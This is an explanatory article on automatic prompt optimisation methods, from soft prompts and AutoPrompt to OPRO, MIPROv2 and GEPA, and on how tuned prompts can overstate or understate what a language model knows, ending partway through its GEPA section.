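# Automatic prompt optimisation and the risk of overstating what a language model knows

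## Tuned prompts and what it means for a model to know something

Automatic prompt optimisation uses a search algorithm to find a prompt that raises a language model's score on a task, without changing the model. A prompt is the text given to the model, such as a question, an instruction or a few worked examples. Small changes in wording can change the score a lot, so the algorithm tries many versions and keeps the best. Engineers do this to get better results from a model they already have. Researchers have also done it to measure what a model learned in training, reasoning that a better prompt brings out more of it.

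A higher score after prompt tuning is hard to interpret because it has several possible causes. The model may already have contained the knowledge, but earlier prompts failed to elicit it. The search may have added information to the prompt that the model lacked. Or, with several hundred prompts tried, one may have scored well by chance.

### The model, the prompt and the search

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Much of the early research in this area used BERT, a 2018 Google model with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. The model replaces each input token with its embedding, a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base, the smaller version) that represents the token in the calculations. Layers of arithmetic then turn the embeddings into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.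 BERT uses these probabilities to fill a gap anywhere in a sentence, while most later models use them to pick the next token of a text.

A model's weights are the numbers that govern this arithmetic, and BERT-base has 110 million of them. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts the words of a very large body of text well, and whatever the model retains from that text must be somewhere in the weights. In a frozen model, the weights stay fixed while someone tunes the prompt. Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues training, which changes the weights and may well teach the model something new.

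*Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to test models for factual knowledge, sorts the methods by whether researchers adapt the input, the model or the output. Prompt optimisation adapts the input and leaves the model unchanged. This makes it attractive as a measuring tool, because the weights, and therefore the knowledge in them, stay the same. But keeping the weights fixed doesn't guarantee that every right answer came from them.

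The target model is the one whose prompt the search is tuning, and the optimiser is the algorithm that proposes and selects prompts, often with the help of another language model. A hard prompt consists of ordinary tokens, which may not form sensible English. A soft prompt is a short series of number vectors that the optimiser adjusts and feeds to the target model in place of token embeddings. Both kinds of prompt usually work as a template with a slot where each new question goes.

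Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify the model with the function its weights compute and treat the prompt as a background condition of the test. They compare the model to a man who is trying to tell real Ming vases from forgeries and may do badly because the room is poorly lit. A good prompt is like better lighting. But a tuned prompt could also be like a note listing the fake vases, which would raise the man's score too.

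Tuning needs examples with known answers, which careful researchers divide into three sets. The optimiser uses the training set to propose prompts and picks the one that scores best on the validation set. The researchers hold back the test set until this choice is final, then measure the chosen prompt on it. For instance, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, used 1,000 facts of each type for tuning, 800 for training and 200 for validation, and tested the result on different facts.

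Prompts are compared on a validation set because they can fit chance features of the training examples. The winning prompt is chosen partly because it happens to suit the validation questions, so its validation score is too high and a separate test set is needed.

### The LAMA benchmark

Much of the argument about tuned prompts began with factual probing, the practice of testing a model for individual facts. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), to find out how well a trained model could serve as a database of facts without further training.

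A fact in LAMA is usually a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). The team wrote one template by hand for each relation. Putting the subject into the template gives a sentence with a gap, "Dante was born in ___", and the model assigns a probability to every candidate word for the gap. Top-1 accuracy, also known as precision at one, is the share of facts for which the most probable word is correct. By the team's definition, a model knows a fact if it fills the gap correctly.

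The part of LAMA that later researchers used most takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database, and covers 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each. Every answer is a single token, because longer answers would have added settings that obscure the measurement. To keep the comparison fair, all models ranked the same roughly 21,000 candidate tokens. BERT-base got 31.1% right and BERT-large, with 340 million weights, got 32.3%.

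Top-1 accuracy can understate or overstate a model's factual knowledge. BERT-large got no credit for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti because it ranked Rome just ahead of the correct answer, Florence, with nearly equal probabilities. It also got no credit for completing "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs", because the answer on file was "dog". On the other hand, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that more than half of the answers for the relation "native language" are French, and that giving the most common answer for every relation scores 22.0% on the same facts. BERT-base's 31.1% is therefore less impressive than it looks, and some of it may be guesswork. Petroni and colleagues also warned that BERT might have picked up which names tend to occur together, without anything one would want to call understanding.

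### The lower-bound argument

Petroni and colleagues noticed that some templates worked better than others for the same relation. They concluded that their scores were a lower bound on what the models know, since the models might hold facts that the templates did not bring out.

Jiang and colleagues argued that a model may have learned a fact from a sentence worded quite differently from the tester's prompt, which makes that prompt a poor query for the fact. For example, BERT's top answer was Intel when given "DirectX is developed by", but Microsoft, the correct answer, when given "DirectX is created by". They collected alternative prompts by mining sentences from Wikipedia and by paraphrasing, and used a separate set of facts to choose and weight them. Combining several prompts for each relation raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 39.6%, which they presented as a tighter lower bound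 on what the model knows.

Let *K* be the share of the test facts that the weights hold, and let *A(t)* be the share the model gets right with prompt *t*. If the model can only get a fact right by holding it, then *A(t)* ≤ *K* for every prompt, so every improvement to the prompt brings the estimate closer to *K* from below. On this view, tuning the prompt cannot lead us to overstate what the model knows.

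The argument holds only if the prompt adds no information about the answers. Leaving aside the guesses, this is close to true for a template that someone wrote by hand before looking at the results. It may not be true for a tuned prompt, because the optimiser built or selected that prompt using facts with their answers attached.

The usual defence was that the facts used to tune the prompt don't overlap with the test facts. As Zhong and colleagues point out, this assumes that learning that Dante was born in Florence should tell you nothing about where John Donne was born. That is reasonable for this pair, but a training set might contain a few hundred people and their native languages, with most of them speaking French. A prompt that only makes the model more likely to answer "French" will then score well on people about whom neither the prompt nor the model holds any information. Zhong and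 colleagues tested the assumption with control experiments, covered in a later section, which apply the same tuning where the knowledge is known to be absent.

### Three senses of "the model knows"

The lower-bound argument shifts between three senses of "know". A model can be said to know a fact if its weights hold it, if an ordinary question retrieves it, or, in the loosest sense, if some prompt, however odd, gets the model to produce the right answer.

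Probing research has often used the loosest sense of "know". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares the field's usage with definitions from philosophy, and points out that under LAMA's approach a model counts as knowing a fact if it answers correctly for one wording. Its example is a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but fills in Hamburg for a longer sentence with the same meaning. Several of the philosophical definitions the paper reviews also exclude lucky guesses, because a guess is not a belief or has no justification, but top-1 accuracy cannot exclude them.

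In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately whether a model holds a fact and whether it can retrieve it. To check whether a model holds a fact, they give it the original passage up to just before the answer and have it either continue the sentence or answer a question about it. The model has to succeed on only one of these tasks, which means getting more than half of the gradable responses out of eight right. They switch off step-by-step reasoning in this test because the model might otherwise work out the answer from other facts. To check whether the model knows the fact, they ask four questions without the passage: two wordings in the direction of the source text, and two that run from the answer back to the subject. The model has to succeed on all four.

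The storage test still relies on a prompt, so it partly resembles the loosest sense of knowing, but it limits which prompts are allowed. Calderon and colleagues allow only passages that resemble the training text and leave out the answer, whereas an optimiser has neither restriction.

Another approach is to look inside the model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) pair right answers with plausible wrong ones and define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a small classifier trained on its internal states. If the classifier's scores do better by a clear margin, the model has what they call hidden knowledge. The definition assumes that nobody trained the classifier on the fact in question. A trained classifier, like a tuned prompt, might be supplying the answer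 itself.

If an ordinary question retrieves a fact, then some prompt does, because the question is itself a prompt. The inference that matters for prompt optimisation is from "some prompt produces the answer" to "the weights hold it", and it requires that the prompt did not add the information. When that condition holds, tuning the prompt is elicitation, which means getting a model to show knowledge or skill that it already has.

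Similar distinctions apply to skills. The weights hold a skill if they contain a procedure for the task, such as adding two numbers, and not just stored answers. In the everyday sense, a model has a skill if it does the task when asked in a normal way. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability in a similar way. It averages performance over a range of questions and prompts, and counts a capability as present only if the average stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. It also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or other steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training.

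The loosest sense also has a counterpart. Harding and Sharadin suggest that machine learning practitioners tend to credit a model with an ability if there is some set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds. They reject this view with a persuasive counterexample. If a model is told to output 57 whatever the question and is then asked for 23 + 34, its answer will be right, but this is no evidence that it can add.

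Most cases are less clear-cut, and skills are harder to assess than facts in one respect. We can check whether a prompt contains the answer to a factual question, but when we test a skill, the optimiser may have written a method into the prompt that helps with every new question of the same kind. Testing on unseen questions therefore can't show whether the model already had the method or got it from the prompt.

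### How a score can mislead

A tuned prompt can make a model seem to know more than it does by supplying information. Some of this information is easy to see, such as a written-out method or a list of likely answers. A reader may not be able to see it when a string of odd tokens or a soft prompt shifts the model towards the most common answer. Using a test set doesn't fix the problem if the training and test questions share the regularity the prompt exploits.

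Choosing the best of many prompts can also overstate what a model knows, because the winner may just have been lucky. Suppose 100 prompts would each get 50% right in the long run. If they are all scored on the same 100 questions and their errors are independent, the best will typically get about 62% or 63%, but on new questions it would get about 50% again. Prompt selection can also hide how many labelled examples a score depended on. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) criticises researchers who said that models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but who had chosen their prompts using a much larger set of held-out ones.

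The last way a tuned prompt can mislead is by fitting too narrowly. It may genuinely do well on fresh questions, but only for one answer format, one style of question or one target model. The score is then correct for that setting but misleading as a general measure of what the model knows. Researchers can test for this by measuring transfer, which is how much a prompt tuned for one model or task helps on another.

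A poor prompt can cause the opposite error by hiding what a model knows. Fill-in-the-blank tests, for example, suit BERT but not most of its successors. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, point out that a model which predicts the next token can't use the words after a gap, as in "___ and Tokyo are twin cities", so applying LAMA to it directly will underestimate what it knows. Question format matters in other tests too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that small models failed multiple-choice questions posed without worked examples, even though they had answered the same questions correctly in open-ended form.

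This error has persisted as models have grown. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 held 95–98% of the facts in their test, but that frontier models still failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when answering without step-by-step reasoning.

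## Tuning prompts with gradients

Jiang and colleagues chose among prompts that they took from Wikipedia sentences or made by paraphrasing. From 2020, researchers also built prompts from scratch using gradients, the same tool used to train the model.

A gradient gives, for each adjustable number, how fast the error rises or falls when that number changes slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the model, and the optimiser then moves each number a little in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient-based prompt optimisation adjusts the prompt this way, instead of the weights as in ordinary training. Computing the gradient still requires access to the weights, so developers can tune prompts this way for their own models, and anyone can do it for a model with public weights, but a customer who can only send text to a model can't.

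### Soft prompt tuning

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) describes the simplest way to tune a soft prompt, which is to put *m* learned vectors in front of the input. Each vector is as long as a token embedding, so the model processes it like another token. The vectors can start as random values or as copies of real token embeddings.

The optimiser takes a batch of training examples, places the same *m* vectors before each one, and runs the frozen model to see how probable it makes each correct answer. It then computes the loss, which is small when those probabilities are high:

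L(P) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | P, xᵢ)

Here P is the set of learned vectors, N is the number of examples, xᵢ is a question and yᵢ is its correct answer. An answer with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to P, and the optimiser takes a small step downhill:

P ← P − η ∇L(P)

The learning rate η sets the step size. The weights appear in the calculation but never change. Lester and colleagues repeated the cycle 30,000 times, with 32 examples in each batch.

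The loss falls whenever the correct answers become more probable, whether the prompt vectors brought out information already in the weights or added new information.

A soft prompt may hold information about the answers even though it is tiny compared with the model. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers contain 81,920 adjustable numbers, or about one for every 100,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. But if the optimiser fits them to 800 facts, as many as Zhong and colleagues used for each type of fact, it has about 100 numbers per fact.

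Lester and colleagues tested the method on T5, a family of Google models, using SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. Soft prompts did worse than fine-tuning on the smaller models but matched it on the largest, which had 11 billion weights. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to ways of adapting models that need little computing power, reports that the largest model scored the same with 5 vectors as with 150. The scores are probably a little too high, because Lester's team used the same examples to decide when to stop tuning and to measure the result.

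Tuning could also make a model look worse than it was. T5 was originally trained to fill in missing passages, and its outputs always began with a special marker. When the team tuned prompts for that version, several mid-sized models scored 0% on many of the tasks because they never produced a valid answer, while the smallest model did better. The problem went away after some further training on ordinary text. So if a model fails after prompt tuning, the optimiser may just not have found a prompt that works.

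### Prefix-tuning and P-tuning

Each layer of a language model computes a new vector for every position in the text, partly through attention, which takes a weighted average of information from other positions. In soft prompt tuning, the optimiser sets the learned vectors only at the input, and the frozen layers compute the rest. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) instead let the optimiser set the values for the added positions at every layer.

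This gives the optimiser many more numbers to adjust. GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 24 layers. At each layer, every position has a key, which affects how much attention it receives, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Both are 1,024 numbers long, so one prefix position takes 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers, compared with 1,024 for one soft prompt vector. There may be no input that would make the frozen layers produce the same keys and values, so a prefix is less like an ordinary prompt than a soft prompt is. Li and Liang found that adjusting the prefix numbers directly made training unstable, so they used a large extra network to generate them from a smaller table of numbers, and discarded that network after training.

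Prefix-tuning made GPT-2 turn tables of data into sentences about as well as fine-tuning did, with about 0.1% as many adjustable numbers as the model has weights. It did slightly worse than fine-tuning when another model, BART, summarised news articles. Written instructions had failed on both models in early trials, so a tester who relied on them would have concluded that the models couldn't do these tasks. But the prefixes were trained on tens of thousands of examples, so they may have supplied part of the method.

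Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) used prefixes for the same reason in *Probing via Prompting*. They wanted to test GPT-2's knowledge of grammar, such as which words are nouns, and found that written instructions worked poorly. A later section covers their control experiments.

P-tuning keeps the learned vectors at the input but spreads them around the question. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced it partly because small changes to a written prompt could greatly change a model's accuracy. For LAMA's questions about where places are located, BERT-base got 31.4% right with "[X] is located in which country? ___", where X is the place. Adding "In" before the gap raised this to 51.1%.

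Liu and colleagues' P-tuning template for BERT had three learned vectors before the subject, three between the subject and the gap, and three after the gap. A small network generated the vectors together, so that each could depend on the others, and the team discarded it after tuning. BERT-base's accuracy on LAMA rose from 31.1% to 48.3%. The accuracy of MegatronLM, which has 11 billion weights, rose from 23.1% to 64.2% on a subset of about 29,000 facts. Liu and colleagues concluded that language models hold far more knowledge than people had believed.

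The comparison with fine-tuning is a reason for caution. On the smaller set of facts, BERT-base scored 52.3% with P-tuning and 51.6% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned score isn't a clean measure of the facts BERT had stored beforehand, because fine-tuning changed its weights. The two methods may have scored similarly because both brought out the same stored facts, or because both picked up the same patterns from the training examples.

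Liu and colleagues froze the model in only some of their experiments. On SuperGLUE, they tuned its weights along with the prompt, so those scores can't be used to argue that the model already had the knowledge.

### OptiPrompt

Zhong and colleagues designed OptiPrompt specifically for factual probing. It uses one prompt for each relation, such as place of birth, in this form:

[X] [V]₁ [V]₂ … [V]ₘ [MASK]

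X is the subject, each V is a learned vector, and the last item is BERT's marker for the gap. The loss is the same as before, averaged over the training facts for that relation:

L_r = −(1/|D_r|) Σ log p(o | t_r(s))

The sum runs over all pairs of a subject s and a correct answer o in the training set D_r, and t_r(s) is the prompt for relation r with the subject filled in. With five vectors of 768 numbers each, the optimiser adjusts 3,840 numbers for each relation.

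The vectors can start from random values or from a written template. LAMA's template for citizenship is "[X] is ___ citizen". OptiPrompt replaces "is" and "citizen" with learned vectors that start as the embeddings of those words. The starting point matters because gradient descent improves the vectors in small steps and may settle on a solution that is far from the best. Starting from the written templates improved the results slightly. OptiPrompt also beat earlier methods on LAMA, although the control experiments in a later section make that gain hard to interpret.

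### AutoPrompt

Gradients are harder to use for hard prompts because an optimiser has to replace a word such as "born" with a different token, rather than shifting it slightly as it would a vector. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens.

AutoPrompt adds a few tokens, typically between three and seven, to every question, all of them starting as blanks. To improve one of them, it computes the gradient *g* of the correct answers' log-probability with respect to the embedding at that position. The estimated benefit of putting token *w* there is

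score(w) = e(w) · g

where e(w) is the embedding of *w* and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Strictly, the estimated change also subtracts the same product for the current token, but that amount is equal for every candidate and doesn't affect the ranking.

One forward and one backward pass are enough to score the whole vocabulary. The scores are rough because a gradient estimates the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. AutoPrompt therefore takes the top candidates, usually between 10 and 100, runs the model with each one, and keeps the one that makes the correct answers most probable. Testing every token this way would take about 30,000 runs for BERT. The search repeats these steps many times, checks the prompt on separate development examples after each round, and returns the best prompt it found.

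The resulting prompts are often gibberish. The best prompt for getting RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to judge whether a film review was positive consisted of the review followed by "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___". With it, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a hand-written prompt ending "this movie was ___". The answer words also differed, so the comparison isn't purely between prompts. Shin and colleagues chose "fantastic" and "terrible" as the two possible answers for the hand-written prompt, but for AutoPrompt they used the training data to choose which words in the gap should count as positive. These included "marvelous" and "philanthrop".

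On LAMA, AutoPrompt raised BERT-base's accuracy from 31.1% to 43.3%, but the effect varied widely between relations. Accuracy rose from under 1% to 55% for the type of music an artist plays and fell from 74% to 40% for "is the capital of". The handwritten prompt for capitals was much better than the one the optimiser found, so even an elaborate search can understate what a model knows.

Shin and colleagues preferred prompts to trained classifiers because a classifier can learn the task itself and give a false positive about what the language model knows. They also saw that AutoPrompt might score well just by putting common answers into the prompt, so they banned proper nouns and any token that was an answer in the training data. But a prompt can make an answer more likely without containing it, and they reported that the prompts often did only this when one answer dominated the training data.

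### Why learned prompts are hard to read

If a prompt might be supplying answers, the natural check is to read it. With AutoPrompt, we know which tokens the model received, even if we can't tell why "Clone totally" helps. To read a soft prompt, researchers usually replace each vector with the token whose embedding is closest to it.

Lester and colleagues looked up the tokens closest to each vector in their tuned prompts. The tokens closest to a single vector often had related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the prompts made no sense when read as sequences. Some tokens did relate to the task. Prompts for a set of yes/no questions contained many vectors close to "science" and "technology", and about a fifth of those questions were about nature or science. The permitted answers also appeared among the closest tokens, even when the vectors had started from random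 values, so the tuning had probably stored a list of them in the prompt. This is mostly harmless, since a written prompt would often list the permitted answers too.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how misleading such readings can be. They chose a text that had nothing to do with the task and tuned a soft prompt to do the task while staying close to that text:

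L′(P) = L(P) + γ · dist(P, T)

L is the usual loss, T is the chosen text as a series of embeddings, dist is the average squared distance between the prompt and T, and γ sets how strongly the optimiser pulls the prompt towards T. The team used GPT-2 Large, five classification tasks and 62 texts. About half of the texts were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences.

On four of the five tasks, the closest tokens overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on average, and accuracy was no more than 2% lower in relative terms than with a freely tuned prompt. On the fifth, sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, the overlap was 86% and accuracy was 2.3% lower by the same measure. One prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, although it read, word for word, as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another read as a line of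 computer code but rated film reviews about as well as a freely tuned prompt.

The team also pulled prompts towards correct descriptions of the tasks. Accuracy fell by about 1.6% on average, compared with 1.5% for prompts pulled towards unrelated texts, so making a prompt resemble a correct description gave no advantage.

They offer two reasons. First, infinitely many vectors share the same closest token, just as many addresses share the same nearest post office. Second, the layers above can turn small differences between those vectors into large differences in the output. Consistent with this, the largest GPT-2 model lost the least accuracy (0.2%) and the smallest lost the most (1.2%). Very short prompts were harder to disguise, and with only four tokens the overlap stayed below 60%.

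These experiments all used GPT-2 models, and Khashabi and colleagues deliberately disguised the prompts. The wording of an undisguised prompt may still give useful clues about what it adds, but harmless-looking wording doesn't prove that a prompt adds nothing.

### Gradient tuning in 2025 and 2026

The models in these early experiments are now old and small. Prefix-tuning in its original form has fallen out of favour for newer models, and many developers instead use LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, using one training example per category. Prefix-tuning scored 21.3% on tasks from the BigBench collection, and LoRA scored 67.4%. One example per category is very little to learn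 from, so the model could probably do much of these tasks already and the prefix failed to draw out that ability.

Wang and colleagues blame the way attention works. Its weights must add up to one, so the prefix and the question compete for influence, and if either is long, it leaves little weight for the other. They moved the learned part outside attention, into a trained matrix whose output the model adds to the attention result, and reached 71.2%. This change is useful for engineers, but the new component is closer to fine-tuning than to a prompt, so its score is weaker evidence of what the frozen model knew.

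Researchers have also used soft prompts in models that process images. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) applies them to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights that takes both images and text. The model had to find objects in 20 specialised image collections, such as aerial photographs and medical scans, with ten tuning examples for each. One to three learned vectors raised the average score from 10.8 to 14.2 on a 100-point scale, equal to the best LoRA result. The soft prompts had 7,168 adjustable numbers on average, compared with about 175 million for that LoRA version.

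Some of the choices that had worked for Lester and colleagues worked less well here. On nine of the collections, the average score was 12.4 with the vectors between the image and the text, and 9.6 with them at the front, where Lester and colleagues had put them. Lester and colleagues had got their best results by starting from the names of the possible answers. Starting from the embedding of a single space, which leaves the model's behaviour almost unchanged at first, worked better here. Prompt length also affected the results, and on one collection a prompt of eight vectors cut the score from 27.6 to 5.9.

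The small prompts and few examples make the claim about elicitation in the paper's title plausible. Soft prompts matched LoRA, but that doesn't establish the claim, because both methods learned from the same labelled images. On the medical images, soft prompts and LoRA both scored below 1, while a specialised detector tuned on the same ten examples reached 35.3. The paper concludes that the general model lacked the knowledge. That may be right, but the failure of two tuning methods is only moderate evidence for it.

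The same researchers also tried a new way to read soft prompts. When asked directly what the vectors meant, the model usually described them as the space they had started from. The researchers then had it describe the training images with the soft prompt in place, and condensed the descriptions into a written instruction. This instruction scored 12.5 when used without any soft prompt. Repeating the procedure with no soft prompt at any stage produced an instruction that scored 12.2, so nearly all of the first instruction's value came from describing the images.

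## Tuning prompts with a language model as the writer

The methods in this section use a language model, called the optimiser model, to write candidate prompts in ordinary English. The optimiser can be a separate model or another copy of the target model. Unlike gradient methods, these methods need only the target model's answers, so they also work on models available only as a paid service.

Newer models can still be very sensitive to wording. *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025) compares two instructions for solving school maths problems. Both mention working in steps and ask for the answer between markers, and neither contains any maths. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, got 37.6% of the test problems right with one and 53.8% with the other.

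### The common loop

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, describe most of these methods as a cycle of generating, evaluating and filtering prompts. A typical search goes like this:

1. Start with one or more prompts, written by a person or by the optimiser model.
2. Run the target model with each prompt on some training questions and score the answers.
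3. Show the optimiser model the results. These may be the scores alone, or they may include the questions, the target's mistakes and the correct answers.
4. Have the optimiser model write new prompts.
5. Score the new prompts, keep the best and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.
6. Choose the prompt with the highest score on the validation set.

Most of the cost comes from scoring the prompts. Testing 100 prompts on 300 questions means generating 30,000 answers, so many methods try each prompt on a small batch first. The total cost can still be low. Zehle and colleagues capped each search at a million tokens, which cost less than $0.15 with a 27-billion-parameter Google model.

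### APE, ProTeGi, OPRO and evolutionary search

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu et al., 2022) introduced the Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which can work with a single pass through the loop. The optimiser model receives some questions with their answers and proposes an instruction that could have produced those answers. From "hot → cold" and "early → late", it might propose "Write the opposite of each word". APE collects many proposals, scores them and keeps the best. Its instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection and on 17 of 21 in another.

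When the task is to give opposites, the instruction only selects a skill the target model already has. But if the examples follow an arbitrary rule, the optimiser model has to infer the rule, and the prompt then supplies it to the target.

ProTeGi, from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023), tries to repair an existing prompt. The optimiser model looks at questions the target model got wrong, writes a criticism of the prompt, and rewrites the prompt to address it. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), a survey, explains that these criticisms are called "textual gradients" because they indicate the direction in which the prompt should change. The comparison is loose, because a written criticism may be wrong.

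ProTeGi tests many rewrites of a prompt. *Introducing MAPO* (2024), which builds on ProTeGi, lists the older method's usual settings as batches of 64 examples, four criticisms at a time, and six rounds, with the best four prompts kept after each. ProTeGi also paraphrases the rewrites to add variety. To save money, it tests candidates on small batches and gives more trials to those that have done well so far, as *GAAPO* (2025) describes. The 2023 survey reports improvements of up to 31% over the starting prompts.

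OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), described in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gives the optimiser model a list of earlier prompts and their scores instead of criticism. The model has to work out what the successful prompts have in common. The best prompts beat human-designed ones by up to 8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by up to 50% on tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a more difficult collection.

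This demands a lot of the optimiser model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) ran the method for 100 rounds with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion weights and with Google's Gemini Pro. A later survey, *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025), concludes that OPRO depends strongly on the model and that smaller models struggle to use a long history. A failed search may therefore reflect the limits of the model writing the prompts more than those of the model answering the questions.

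Evolutionary methods keep a population of prompts and discard the low scorers. In *EvoPrompt* (2023), the optimiser model combines parts of existing prompts and alters the result. The method improved on human-written instructions and earlier optimisers across 31 datasets. The optimiser model doesn't need to see any questions, so information about the task can enter only through the choice of which prompts are kept. This limits how much information gets in, but selection can still favour a prompt that scored well by luck or that happens to push the target model towards common answers.

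### MIPROv2

Many applications call a language model several times, for example to write a search query, summarise the results and answer a question. DSPy, a software framework from Stanford, treats the prompt for each call as something to tune. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, an optimiser for such programs, and DSPy now includes a later version, MIPROv2.

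MIPRO first runs the program on training questions and keeps the runs that end in a good answer. Each of these runs, including its reasoning, can serve as a worked example in the prompt. Next, the optimiser model writes possible instructions from a summary of the data, a description of the program and some worked examples. Finally, MIPRO searches for the best combination of instructions and worked examples.

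In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran MIPROv2 with 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. That gives 324 combinations for one prompt and over 100,000 for a program with two, which is too many to test. MIPROv2 therefore uses Bayesian search, which chooses combinations to try based on the results of earlier trials. It divides those trials into a better and a worse group, then estimates how typical a combination *v* is of the better group, ℓ(v), and of the worse group, g(v). It next tries the combination with the highest ratio ℓ(v)/g(v).

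*Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) describes the remaining steps. MIPROv2 scores each combination on a small batch of validation questions, periodically retests the top scorers on the whole validation set, and returns the best of those. In the paper's experiments, the worked examples came from the training set and the optimiser never saw the test set.

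Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tuned prompts for Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The table gives average test scores over five runs for four of their tasks.

| Task | Starting prompt | Tuned instructions only | Worked examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris: identify a flower from its measurements | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris, with a species name misspelt in the prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
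| Heart Disease: yes/no diagnosis from patient data | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |
| HotPotQA Conditional: answer format depends on the type of answer | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |

Worked examples more than doubled the score on Iris. A few simple rules solve that task almost completely, and the starting prompt didn't include them. The examples pair measurements with species, so the model may have inferred the rules from the prompt. But Iris is a famous dataset from 1936, so the examples may also have helped the model draw on something in its training data.

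The starting score on Heart Disease was well below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing on a yes/no question. The model may have given unusable answers or consistently favoured the wrong answer, so part of the increase probably corrected an unfairly low score. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues think that good examples teach successful reasoning and not just the format, because different sets of examples led to very different scores. For this task, Llama-3-8B had written the reasoning in the examples itself, which suggests that it could already reason that way. The labels still helped by identifying the runs that ended in the right diagnosis.

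Someone had accidentally written "versicolour" for "versicolor" in the prompt, and the starting score was nine points lower with the error than without it. Tuning the instructions more than made up the loss, so the poor prompt had hidden some of what the model could do.

### GEPA

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) combines evolutionary search with written feedback. The optimiser model sees the target's reasoning and answers, the scores, and an explanation of what went wrong, such as a compiler's error message or a list of documents that a search missed. Agrawal and colleagues' algorithm, in simplified form, is:

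```
split the labelled examples into a feedback set and a validation set
pool = [starting prompt]
score the starting prompt on every validation question

while budget remains:
    parent = choose a prompt that is best on some validation question
    batch  = a few examples from the feedback set
    run the target model with parent on batch
    record its reasoning, answers, scores and written feedback
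    child  = the optimiser model's rewrite of parent, given this record
    if child scores higher than parent on batch:
        add child to pool
        score child on every validation question

return the prompt in pool with the best average validation score
```

"Pareto" refers to how GEPA chooses the parent prompt. Suppose prompt A gets the first three of four validation questions right, B gets only the fourth, and C gets only the first. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question and better on some. It keeps B despite its low average because B may contain a useful idea that A lacks. It then picks each remaining prompt in proportion to the number of questions on which it is best, so A is the parent three times out of four and B once.

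Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B model. The average score was 48.8 with the starting prompts, 54.9 when the search always rewrote the prompt with the best average, and 61.3 with GEPA's rule. Always rewriting the top-scoring prompt tended to get the search stuck on one idea.

The PUPA task shows how a prompt develops. The target model, GPT-4.1 Mini, has to rewrite a user's request so that an outside model can help without receiving any private information. The feedback includes one score for the quality of the final response and another for how much private information leaked. The starting prompt contains only an instruction to write a privacy-preserving request, and it scored 82.3 in the search.

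In the first successful round, the optimiser model turned this into a page of instructions telling the target to remove or generalise names, dates, places and web addresses, and to work out whether the user wants a translation, advice or something else. The score rose to 91.0.

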